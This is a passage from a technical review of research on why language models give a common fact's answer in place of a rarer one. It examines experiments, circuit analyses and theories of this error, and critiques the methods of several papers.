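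With larger datasets, onset came earlier and recovery was slower. The earlier onset is partly due to measuring time in passes through the data, because a pass through ten times as much data contains ten times as many updates to the parameters. This does not explain the slower recovery, which took more passes even though each pass contained more updates. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) reports similar evidence. Its models learned facts from a database of subjects, relations and objects, and more data raised the rate of false answers at a given model size. Models needed at least 20 passes to come close to their lowest rate. The study counted all false answers, including those that did not belong to a competing fact.

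Huang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with invented facts in English, which they generated with a language model and checked by hand. For example, five statements about an imaginary "Starfire Crystal Engine" have the answer "Pure Nova", and a sixth, about cold ignition, has the answer "Quantum Flux". They fine-tuned a pretrained 70-million-parameter model on datasets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 million tokens. There was little or no onset, because a pretrained model picks up the common pattern almost at once. More data again slowed recovery. Recovery also took longer than with random tokens, which they attribute to the greater complexity of natural language.

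### The overshadowed facts' share of the loss

Training reduces the loss, which is high for an example when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Huang and colleagues recorded the share of the total loss that came from overshadowed examples in each pass. When P is 5, one example in six is overshadowed, so this share starts at about 17% if all the answers are equally unfamiliar. Early in training, the loss falls mostly because the model learns the dominant answer, and R climbs towards 100%. Once the model has learned the dominant examples, most of the remaining loss comes from the overshadowed ones. In models of different sizes, R began to fall as the overshadowed examples' share of the loss approached its peak.

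The timing fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that overshadowing results from insufficient optimisation of the rarer facts. But the share has to rise whenever a model learns the dominant examples first, whatever the reason. A stronger test would be to give overshadowed examples more weight early in training and check whether R peaks lower or falls sooner. Huang and colleagues do not report such a test.

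They suggest the same process explains overshadowing in large pretrained models. A large model trained on a large body of text would enter the state early, and the number and variety of rare facts would then keep it there. None of their experiments used ordinary pretraining text, so this is still a conjecture.

*LensLapse* (2026), a browser tool for inspecting models at successive points in training, gives one example from real pretraining. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the probability of "the" after "The capital of Japan is the city of" peaks midway through training and then declines, while the probability of "Tokyo" rises late, with temporary drops. This resembles the onset of overshadowing and recovery from it, but "the" is just a frequent word, not the answer to a competing fact. Recovery in ordinary pretraining may not be permanent, since *LMEnt* (2025) found that models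 continue to forget facts as well as learn them.

### Whether larger models overshadow more

In both papers, Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models show more overshadowing. They argue that a larger model compresses its training data more efficiently and that this compression blurs the distinction between a rare fact and a common one. The PhantomCircuit results only partly support this. Larger models started giving the dominant answer sooner, but their R stayed above 90% for less time and fell faster afterwards.

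The point at which training stops can therefore determine which model has the higher rate. Early on, a large model's rate may already be near 100% while a small model's is still rising. Later, the large model may have recovered while the small model's rate is still near its peak. If Zhang and colleagues stopped training during the onset, their results would agree with PhantomCircuit's.

This is possible but hard to confirm. If Zhang and colleagues trained on each combination of P and L separately, a 5:1 set contained 600 examples, and 40 passes in batches of 16 made 1,500 updates. A model in PhantomCircuit made about 27,000 updates in a single pass through the middle-sized dataset. The smaller Pythia models could well have stopped training before their rates peaked. But Zhang and colleagues probably started from pretrained models, and pretrained models had almost no onset in the PhantomCircuit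 fine-tuning experiment.

Differences in batch size could also have produced some of the apparent effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues used 16 examples per update for the Pythia and Phi models but one for GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. These last three were therefore updated 16 times as often per pass through the data, at the same learning rate, and they also had the highest rates on random facts at 10:1. Batch size was constant within the Pythia family, where the average rate barely changed up to 1.4 billion parameters.

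R can also rise with size while a model's knowledge of rare facts improves. Suppose a small model answers 10% of overshadowed questions correctly, gives the dominant answer to 20%, and gives unrelated wrong answers to the rest. A larger model answers 40% correctly and gives the dominant answer to 50%. If both always answer the dominant question correctly, R rises from 0.2 to 0.5 even though accuracy on the overshadowed questions quadruples. Accuracy on rare facts does rise with size, and this is well enough established that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses knowledge of obscure facts to estimate how many parameters closed models have.

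*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why larger models might recover faster. It starts from a simplified network that learns several tasks at once. Each task consists of features, and a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength. A network with room for N features ends up with the N that have the highest utility. For example, a feature of strength 4 in a task that makes up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.04. A small network will leave it out if higher-utility features from common tasks fill the available space, even though the network could have learned the rare task if trained on that task alone.

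Training dynamics add to the problem. A rare example moves the parameters slightly in a useful direction. In a small network, the common tasks still produce large updates, which undo this change before the next rare example arrives. A larger network learns the common tasks so thoroughly that their updates become small, so it retains what it learned from the rare example.

To test this in language models, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks, comparing tokens and a form of addition, into the text at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. Spacing the examples further apart made learning worse even when the total number stayed the same.

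The study also measured how much updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, using a similarity score where 0 means no overlap. The score averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with wide variation between batches, and was practically zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that size reduces interference. However, the inserted tasks follow rules that a model can generalise, whereas it has to memorise an isolated fact. The study also did not examine whether a common answer replaced the rare one.

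These findings make it unlikely that larger models are more prone to overshadowing in general. Larger models seem to learn both the common pattern and its exceptions sooner, at least when the exceptions recur often enough. They are not always faster, though. In *LensLapse*, the 70-million-parameter Pythia acquired "Tokyo" at step 8,000, while the 160-million-parameter version did so at step 32,000. A decisive comparison would use one model family and one batch size, and would report both R and accuracy throughout training.

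### How researchers trace a circuit

PhantomCircuit also analyses the network's internal workings. Each layer of a Pythia model contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between token positions, and its attention scores determine how much it takes from each one. An MLP processes the information at each position separately. Researchers can draw the network as a graph with these components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of this graph that is supposed to account for a particular behaviour.

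Huang and colleagues constructed their circuits in four steps:

1. They chose two prompts with the same shared context. One contained the distinguishing token of the overshadowed fact and the other that of a dominant fact.
2. They ran both prompts through the model and recorded each component's output, called its activation. Subtracting one activation from the other shows how strongly the component responds to the change of token.
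3. They scored every edge by multiplying this difference by a gradient, which estimates how much a change at that point would favour the correct answer over the dominant one. If the difference is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the score is 0.6. To make the estimate more reliable, they averaged the gradient over several points between the two prompts.
4. They removed the edges whose scores, positive or negative, were close to zero. The remaining edges and the components they connect form the circuit.

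Repeating the procedure at different points in training shows how the circuit develops. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) had already followed circuits through continued pretraining and found that they form first and are optimised later.

### Heads that attend to the distinguishing token

R was low when the circuit's average attention to the distinguishing token was high, and it rose as that attention fell. Individual heads followed the same pattern. Huang and colleagues labelled a head "high attention" if it gave the distinguishing token a score above 0.2. Such heads appeared in the circuit as R declined, and some of them disappeared when R rose. The threshold is modest, since a head that spread its attention evenly over the prompt's five tokens would give each of them 0.2.

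Huang and colleagues examined head 1 of layer 5 as an example. They tracked the answer through the network with the logit lens, a technique that reads off the model's provisional prediction after each layer. The dominant answer was ahead in the earlier layers, and the correct answer overtook it at layer 5. Head 1 of that layer concentrated on the distinguishing token. According to Huang and colleagues, it received information from the MLP in layer 4 and passed it to the MLP in layer 5, which raised the correct answer's score and slowed the growth of the dominant answer's score.

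The last part of that description is hard to reconcile with Pythia's design. The heads and the MLP in each layer work in parallel on the same input, so a head in layer 5 has no direct connection to the MLP in layer 5. A component may be mislabelled, or the graph may have been drawn for a different type of network.

The method also makes it almost inevitable that the circuit will include heads that attend to the distinguishing token. The two prompts differ only in that token, so any difference in activations must originate there, and the circuit is built from those differences. The finding that attention to the token grows as overshadowing fades is more informative, but it is still a correlation. Huang and colleagues do not report switching off head 1 of layer 5 to check whether the dominant answer returns, which would show whether the model depends on that head.

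### Repair by pruning

Another experiment tried to correct errors by running only the circuit, without the rest of the network. It used the 410-million-parameter Pythia after fine-tuning on invented facts, at a stage when the model was recovering but still gave some dominant answers. For each prompt, an automated procedure deleted one token at a time to identify the overshadowed one, then replaced it with "something" to create the contrasting prompt. A search algorithm looked for the number of circuit edges that best separated the correct answer from the dominant one.

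Four cases in the appendix show the probabilities, in percent, of the first token of each answer.

| Case | Dominant answer, full model | Correct answer, full model | Dominant answer, circuit | Correct answer, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrono-Filter device | 73.7 | 20.4 | 15.0 | 32.2 |
| Psionic wave emitters | 37.2 | 17.7 | 3.8 | 46.3 |
| Ectoplasmic Conduit | 49.3 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 47.2 |
| Shard Relic | 91.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 51.0 |

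(For the Chrono-Filter, the paper prints the results of the full model and the circuit the wrong way round. The differences in score that it gives for the same case show the intended order.)

The correct answer ranked first in all four circuits. In the Ectoplasmic Conduit case, it had a probability of only 2.4% in the full model, so the network evidently held some information that its output did not reflect. But the paper reports only these cases and one more in the main text, and gives no success rate over a larger set. The search also adjusted each circuit to favour a particular answer on a particular prompt. Without a control, it is unclear whether the same search could make a wrong answer rank first just as easily. Huang and colleagues describe the method as specific to individual instances and leave a full evaluation for future work.

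### How reliable circuits are

The interpretation of PhantomCircuit depends on the assumption that a change in the circuit reflects a change in how the network computes its answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. After reading A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C again, it had to produce D. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training text and added a mixed control group, which made five conditions. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in total.

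The researchers found no reliable evidence that the models process rare and common tokens by different computations. Circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but circuits for the same frequency band differed almost as much. Two circuits from the same band shared 39% to 80% of their combined edges, depending on the model, and circuits from different bands shared only one to three percentage points less. Of the edges that appeared in just one band, only 1–2% turned up consistently in repeated extractions. Adding these edges to the core that all the bands shared improved performance on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own band.

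The tests could detect a real difference. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, their method detected the separation.

This criticism seriously weakens some of the claims in PhantomCircuit. Heads that appear in a circuit after one pass and disappear after another may reflect noise in the extraction, and Huang and colleagues do not report extracting circuits repeatedly at the same point in training. Their scoring method is also weak by this test. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a similar gradient-based method recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of models above 160 million parameters. A slower method that removes edges one by one and measures the effect recovered 79–99% with circuits of the same size.

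The criticism applies less to other parts of the analysis. Most of the components known to carry out copying belonged to the core that all the bands shared, so the procedure can find important heads even when many edges vary. Attention scores are direct measurements of the network, and averaging them over all the heads, not only those in the circuit, would show whether attention to the distinguishing token increases during recovery. The comparison is also limited, because copying a token from the prompt differs from recalling a fact, and token frequency differs from fact frequency. The criticism is still a good reason not to treat head 1 of layer 5 as the established mechanism, though it does not refute the link between attention and overshadowing.

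### Errors that look like recall from the inside

Cheang, Chan and colleagues studied a related kind of error in larger, pretrained models. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, they tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 12,293 questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database, to find out whether wrong answers based on learned associations arise in the same way as correct ones. In their example, a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears in text about him, instead of Honolulu.

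To identify such errors, the researchers blocked attention from the tokens that name the subject, here "Barack Obama", and measured how much the probabilities of possible answers changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if blocking the subject changed these probabilities by more than the average for correctly answered questions. They classed the other wrong answers as unassociated hallucinations, meaning that the model had made little use of the subject. Llama answered 3,506 questions correctly and produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

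Associated hallucinations closely resembled correct recall inside the network. The internal representation of the subject was about equally strong in both, and roughly 5% weaker in the middle layers for unassociated hallucinations. By layer 25, the average similarity between the last-token representations of different prompts had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. Part of the resemblance comes from the selection test, which picks out errors that depend heavily on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found similar results when they disturbed the representations of the subject and of the last token, which the selection had not used.

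The resemblance makes these errors hard to detect. The researchers tested detectors based on the model's internal activity, the answer's probability and the subject's popularity. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

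| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Representation of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

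For Llama, the detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated hallucinations and between 0.86 and 0.93 on other hallucinations. Answer probability did not help detect associated hallucinations, because the model assigned them about the same probability as its correct answers. Training the model to decline questions that led to these hallucinations also worked poorly.

Associated hallucinations are more common for well-known subjects. The researchers divided subjects into three groups by their monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 1% of Llama's answers were associated hallucinations, 5% were correct and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. In the most popular group, the figures were 14%, 52% and 34%. Associated hallucinations rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. This fits the idea that a fact doesn't have to be obscure to be overshadowed, since a famous person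 has many facts that can compete with one another.

The Obama error could be a case of overshadowing, with his name as part of the shared context, "born" as the distinguishing token, and Chicago as the dominant answer. But Cheang and colleagues did not count how often the competing facts appeared in training or check whether the model had neglected the word "born". An error can fall into their category without a competing fact or a neglected word.

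Some overshadowing errors would not count as associated hallucinations. In the location task of Zhang and colleagues, a model that answers "Dubai" for every event ignores the subject. Blocking attention to the subject would hardly change its answer, so the test would label the error unassociated. The low AUROC for associated hallucinations therefore applies at most to overshadowing in which the subject is part of the shared context. To test for overshadowing directly, researchers could instead block attention to the distinguishing tokens. If the model still gave a competing fact's answer with almost the same probability, those tokens had little influence on the answer.

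## Mathematical explanations of why common facts displace rare ones

A simplified calculation with two facts and two possible answers illustrates why a model that learns by reducing its average loss would learn the common answer first and the exception later. Suppose the model ignores the tokens that distinguish the two facts and predicts by frequency. With P dominant examples for each overshadowed one, it gives the dominant answer a probability of P/(1 + P) and the other answer 1/(1 + P). The loss on an example, in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. An even guess between two answers has a loss of 0.693 nats, and a certain, correct prediction has a loss of zero.

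| P | Average loss | Saving compared with an even guess | Loss on each dominant example | Loss on each overshadowed example | Overshadowed share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.637 | 0.057 | 0.405 | 1.10 | 58% |
| 10:1 | 0.305 | 0.389 | 0.095 | 2.40 | 72% |
| 100:1 | 0.056 | 0.638 | 0.010 | 4.62 | 82% |

The average loss equals the entropy of the split between the two answers. This is also the most that learning what the distinguishing tokens mean could still reduce the loss. At 2:1, nearly all of the possible reduction comes from learning the distinction. At 100:1, learning the frequencies reduces the loss by 0.638 nats and learning the distinction by only another 0.056, so a model at first has much more to gain from favoring the common answer.

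The loss on each overshadowed example is log(1 + P), where P is the ratio of dominant to overshadowed examples, so it grows with the imbalance. When that ratio is 100:1, the loss is over 460 times the loss on a dominant example. The overshadowed examples therefore make up most of the remaining loss, as they did in the PhantomCircuit experiments when recovery began.

Recovery can still be slow. The average push training gives the overshadowed fact's distinguishing token is the token's frequency, 1/(1 + P), times the error in its predicted probability, P/(1 + P). This push is 0.22 at 2:1 and 0.0098 at 100:1, about 23 times weaker. Weight decay pulls parameters back towards zero, and if it outweighs such a weak push, the model may never learn the exception. This could be why Zhang and colleagues saw more errors with stronger weight decay.

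Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved something similar for a simplified network with one attention head. Each prompt in their task contains a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among meaningless tokens, and the answer depends on both. During training, the network passes through what they call a "hallucination" stage, in which it uses only the relation. At that stage, it assigns the same probabilities to capitals whichever country the prompt names. A model that answers "Dubai" to every question in the location task of Zhang and colleagues behaves the same way. The North Korea example differs because the model uses the country and neglects "singer", which is closer to a relation than a subject.

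*Nichani and colleagues* did not vary the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.

*Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) uses the same task to study how the choice of optimizer changes the sequence, so the length of the stage may depend on the optimizer as well as the data.

### The generalisation bound

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing differently in their 2025 paper. They point out that the log-linear law has the same form as an earlier law of memorisation, which also involves the logarithms of frequency, length and model size. They suggest that a model first memorises common facts and then generalises from them, and that overshadowing is a by-product of the second step. To support this, they derive an upper limit, or bound, on the model's loss on dominant facts it has not seen:

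true loss ≲ training loss + 2μ × complexity + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

- The training loss is the average loss on the m dominant examples in the training data.
- The complexity is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions available to the model can fit random noise. If they can fit noise, a low training loss guarantees less about new examples.
- The factor μ measures how sharply the loss reacts to a change in the model's output. This is where relative length, L, enters.
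- The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With δ at 5%, the term is 0.87 for two examples, 0.39 for ten and 0.12 for 100.

Zhang and colleagues hold the number of overshadowed examples, n, constant, so m rises with P. A higher m or L lowers the bound. They interpret a lower bound as better generalisation of the dominant facts, and therefore more hallucination.

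The bound does not establish this, because it depends on m, the number of dominant examples, but not on n, the number of overshadowed ones. With 100 dominant examples, the bound is the same whether there is one overshadowed example or 100, although P is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The loss can also rise while its upper bound falls. For example, the bound could fall from 5 nats to 2 while the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The bound may be very loose, since μ contains a sum over every wrong token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 terms for Pythia. Its shape also doesn't match the law, because the last term falls with the square root of m rather than its logarithm.

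The bound depends on L through a function, h(L), that Zhang and colleagues assume rather than derive. They compare the loss for a wrong answer after a shorter and a longer context, averaged over all the tokens in the sentence, and conclude that the loss is lower after the longer context. They then insert h⁻¹(L) into the formula for the loss and state only that h increases with L. For the bound to fall as L grows, h⁻¹ has to mean 1/h, not the inverse function. The comparison also assumes that late in training the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the data, so that a wrong answer has a probability near zero, but a model that met this condition on every prompt would make no overshadowing errors.

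To derive such errors, one would need a formula for the probability of the dominant answer to the overshadowed question. In the earlier notation, where C is the dominant answer and E the correct answer to the prompt with A and D, the simplest candidate is

log [p(C | A, D) / p(E | A, D)] = log P − w.

Here w is the strength of the evidence the model draws from the distinguishing token D. If that evidence favours E by a factor of 20, the dominant answer has a probability of 33% at 10:1 and 83% at 100:1. Its probability follows an S-shaped curve in log P. The difficult part would be deriving how w depends on n, L, model size and training length.

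### Associations between fragments and answers

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* provides a theory of what that evidence consists of. It treats a prompt as a collection of subsequences, which are fragments made by deleting tokens and keeping the rest in order. The association between a fragment and an output is

Ψ = log [p(output | fragment in the prompt) / p(output)].

If a name appears in 1% of all outputs but in 8% of outputs to prompts that contain a certain fragment, the association Ψ between the name and the fragment is log 8, or about 2.1. The main proposition is that an output's log-probability equals the log of its base rate plus its associations with all the fragments in the prompt. When one fragment dominates and the base rates are similar, a hallucination occurs if the wrong output's strongest association with any fragment, including the whole prompt, exceeds the right output's.

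In the paper's example, a model has to name a successful singer born in New York and has already written "El". It continues with "Elton John", who is English, instead of "Elvis Crespo". Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, because he wrote songs for the film and the word "never" does not cancel that association.

The proposition assumes that fragments contribute independently, but fragments of one sentence overlap. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens and therefore 127 fragments. If "North", "Korea" and "North Korea" each made a name eight times as likely, adding their associations would multiply its probability by 512, and a base rate of 1% would become more than 500%. The paper supports the assumption with a theorem that a transformer can represent different fragments in nearly separate directions. The theorem doesn't show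 that training produces such representations, and even if it did, the fragments would not become statistically independent in text.

According to a second proposition, when a simplified network is trained, the learning signal for a fragment is at most proportional to the fragment's frequency multiplied by the gap between the model's prediction and the data. The figure of 0.0098 given above for a 100:1 ratio comes from the same product. Even a large error on a rare fragment therefore changes the parameters only slightly.

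The researchers also developed a procedure for finding the fragment behind a given hallucination:

1. They make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones.
2. They run the model on the variants and calculate how strongly each single token is associated with the hallucination.
3. They keep the 20 best candidates, extend each by one more token from the prompt, and again keep the best 20.
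4. They repeat this to find the best fragment of each length.

The researchers tested each fragment by placing it in new text, filled in with random tokens or by other language models, and counting how often the same hallucination came back. With fragments half as long as the original prompt, the hallucination returned in 46.5% of cases on average for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% for OLMo-7B. The best of the other attribution methods reached 19.8% and 27.5%, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from a link but described a different, famous paper on the Adam optimiser. Pieces of the link surrounded by nonsense still led it to mention the Adam paper.

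The researchers also searched OLMo's training text and found that a fragment triggered a hallucinated output more reliably when documents containing the fragment more often contained that output too (a correlation of 0.72). This supports the idea that the associations come from the training data. The comparison with other methods is less informative because the procedure searches for fragments that work across many contexts, and the test scores them on the same ability. The tests did not measure how strongly the prompt was tied to the correct answer, so they do not check the central inequality.

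Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a related theory in terms of probabilities. In their theorem, the odds of a shortcut answer over the correct one depend on how much more frequent the shortcut was in training, multiplied by how much more confidently the model answers when it takes the shortcut. The proof assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two options, which comes close to assuming overshadowing. A more general version lets the prompt change their relative plausibility up to a limit, and the shortcut answer is still more likely if its advantage in frequency is large enough.

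Hu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 2,925 questions, each with a description that fitted two similar scientists and a fact that ruled one of them out. All eight model settings erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what would be expected if fame alone caused the errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% otherwise. They conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award. They could not confirm this because the training data are not public, but the result shows that a name's overall popularity is a poor substitute for P.

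### Interference between facts in the same weights

Frequency counts do not explain why similar prompts compete, but associative memory offers one explanation. It is a model of storage in which a single matrix maps input vectors to output vectors. Storing a fact means multiplying its input and output vectors together and adding the result to the matrix, so all facts are stored in the same entries. The version in *A Tale of Tails* (2024) also gives each fact a weight, because a model learns some facts faster than others.

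Suppose two facts have unrelated answers, and their input vectors have an overlap c, which ranges from 0 for unrelated prompts to 1 for identical ones. When the matrix receives the overshadowed fact's prompt, the correct answer's score is the weight of the overshadowed fact, and the dominant answer's score is c times the weight of the dominant fact. The dominant answer therefore scores higher if the dominant fact's weight is more than 1/c times the overshadowed fact's weight.

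If a prompt's vector is the average of unrelated token vectors, two prompts that share one token in five have an overlap of 0.2, and the dominant fact must have more than five times the weight of the rarer one to displace it. If they share four in five, the overlap is 0.8 and a ratio of 1.25 is enough. This case explains the effect of L without assuming a function for it. In this case, further training can also correct the error by increasing the weight of the overshadowed fact until both prompts retrieve the right answer.

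Such confusion can occur even in a memory with plenty of room. Nichani and colleagues proved that, if the vectors are random, a matrix can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of parameters. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives the exact limit for large matrices as p log p / d² = 1/2, where p is the number of facts and d is the length of the vectors. For d = 1,000, that is about 46,500 facts. But random vectors of this length typically overlap by only about 0.03, far less than prompts that share most of their words. The result also requires each fact to have its own answer. Nichani and colleagues note that when many facts share an answer, as in the location task, a single matrix may store as few as d facts, here 1,000.

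Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether errors come from similarity between facts or from the model's limited capacity. They fine-tuned models on invented facts and checked whether the models could still recall real ones. Some of the invented subjects had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Forgetting grew sharply with the number of new facts when the names were realistic. For example, a model trained on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece could make mistakes about Milan. There was almost no forgetting with random identifiers, even after a million new facts.

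If the models had run out of capacity, both kinds of name should have caused forgetting. The result is strong evidence for interference between similar facts. It is not direct evidence for overshadowing, because the models learned the new facts after the old ones, whereas in overshadowing common and rare facts can compete throughout training.

The interference explanation also predicts a different effect of model size than Zhang and colleagues do. Random vectors overlap less as they get longer, so a network four times as wide would have about half the typical overlap. *Predictable Confabulations* similarly treats a fact as a signal and interference from other facts as noise. Across four model families, recall followed an S-shaped curve as a function of a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and topic frequency. This counts against the claim that larger models blur rare facts because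 they compress more, although the curve describes correct recall, not which wrong answer replaces it.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) further objects that explanations based on compression do not account for the form the errors take. In its own theory, a model with limited memory accepts many false statements as true because true ones are rare among plausible statements. That theory treats facts as random, so it does not predict which competing fact displaces the correct one. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes memories that settle into a state between two stored patterns and return something that matches neither. This resembles an amalgamated hallucination only loosely, because a model usually answers an overshadowed question with the competing fact's answer unchanged.

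### Relations that are easy to complete

Language models may give false answers more often about some relations than others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, built on the observation that a single linear formula can often approximate how a model gets from a subject to its answer. Roughly the same formula works for many landmarks when the question is which country they are in. The researchers proposed that a model can apply this formula to a landmark it has never encountered and get a plausible country. No good linear formula exists for finding a company's chief executive, so the model may be more likely to decline to answer.

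Researchers measured how linear 15 relations were by fitting a linear formula to each and testing, on pairs left out of the fitting, how much closer it brought the model's representation of a subject to that of the correct answer. They then asked four models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, 200 questions per relation about invented subjects, and counted any definite answer as a hallucination. One model, for example, placed the made-up star "Bolo-03459" in Scorpius. The models hallucinated more often on more linear relations, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 depending on the model.

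The models' wrong answers about real subjects were also more often of the right type, such as an existing but incorrect country, when the relation was more linear. But when the models gave an answer, they were more accurate on these relations. Linearity seems to help a model both learn true facts and produce false ones where it has learned nothing.

Lu and colleagues did not test overshadowing, because their invented subjects have no correct facts for common ones to displace. They describe their evidence as correlational. Relations such as "country" have a few very common answers, and the study's statistical checks could not fully separate the effect of those answers from the effect of linearity. An important alternative explanation for overshadowing is that a model answers "United States" simply because it is a frequent answer. A direct test would keep P the same for several relations and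 check whether the dominant answer displaces the correct one more often in the more linear relations.

### Where the explanations differ

These explanations overlap, but each implies a different way to reduce the error.

| Explanation | What should reduce the error | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | Longer training on the same data | Small models recovered in PhantomCircuit |
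| Generalisation bound | Fewer dominant examples, however many overshadowed ones there are | No experiment separates this from P |
| Fragment associations | Removing the trigger from the prompt | Triggers often reproduced the error in other text |
| Interference | Making the two prompts less similar | Random identifiers caused almost no forgetting |
| Relational linearity | Asking about a less linear relation | Correlation across 15 relations, with invented subjects |

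The generalisation bound would be the easiest to test. Researchers could train one model on 100 dominant examples and one overshadowed example, and another on 100 of each. If the number of dominant examples determines the error rate, the two models should have similar error rates. The loss calculation and the interference model both predict far fewer errors with the balanced set. Testing interference would require changing the overlap between the prompts while holding P and the number of examples constant. If dissimilar prompts produced just as many dominant answers, the model would probably be guessing the most frequent answer rather than confusing two similar facts.

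## What trained and deployed models do with similar names and facts

Experiments with invented facts show that imbalance in the training text raises the rate of overshadowing errors, but they don't measure how often those errors occur in the models people use. Studies of trained models can show that a model confuses two people or ranks a famous wrong answer above an obscure right one, but not that an imbalance in the training text caused the mistake, because nobody varied the imbalance while holding everything else constant. Famous people, for example, appear in more texts than obscure people do, but those texts are probably also longer, more varied and clearer about whom they describe.

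### Searching OLMo's training text

Most developers keep their training text private, so outsiders cannot count how often a fact appears in it. But anyone can search Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo-7B. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues gave OLMo-7B requests that combined two conditions, such as a gender and an occupation, and counted how often the competing combinations appeared in Dolma. They report five such requests.

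| Request | Answers that did not fit | Mentions in Dolma | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding female AI scientists | Two men and a journalist | 431 : 0 | Undefined |
| Outstanding male nurses | A soccer player and a woman | 112,177 : 5,124 | 22 |
| Outstanding black scientists | Two white people, an Asian scientist and an actress | 120,650 : 15,204 | 7.9 |
| Famous homosexual marriages | Barack and Michelle Obama | 15,446 : 4,045 | 3.8 |
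| Who was not a theoretical physicist known for relativity | Albert Einstein | 11,365 : 7,265 | 1.6 |

These answers look like overshadowing, since most of them meet one condition and miss the other. The counts are harder to interpret. Dolma evidently contains text about at least one female AI scientist, because the model's first answer was Fei-Fei Li. If it contained none, the model would lack the knowledge, and there would be no fact to overshadow. The search probably counted set phrases and missed articles that describe a woman's research without calling her a "female AI scientist". Phrase counts can also err in the other direction, because writers are more likely to mention a nurse's gender when the nurse is a man.

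The row on nurses has a further problem. The paper labels it "male>female", although the larger number presumably refers to female nurses. It also labels the row "soccer>nurses", and in the case of the soccer player the model neglected the word "nurses", not "male". A surplus of female nurses in the corpus would not explain that. (The answer on marriages contains an error that the paper does not mark. It pairs David Burtka with "Neil Patrick Gaskarth", when his husband is the actor Neil Patrick Harris.)

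The five requests also don't give an error rate, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how many similar requests OLMo answered correctly. Nor do they report how it did on requests where both combinations were about equally common. The Einstein question comes closest, with a ratio of only 1.6, and the model still got it wrong. That error may have more to do with the word "not" than with frequency. The probe shows that this kind of error occurs after ordinary pretraining, but it is weak evidence for a link between the errors and the counts.

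### Counting facts instead of phrases

A better count has to include mentions of a person or place under any name. A text search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns the city. *LMEnt*, released in September 2025, labels about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, using the encyclopedia's own hyperlinks and software that works out what names and pronouns refer to. The researchers then trained models of 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on the labelled text, so they know which facts each model was trained on and when.

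The test questions came from PopQA, a public set that covers both popular and obscure subjects. Accuracy followed the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer more closely than it followed views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Many studies use page views to estimate how often a subject appears in training data, so this result is a reason to treat their measures of popularity as approximate.

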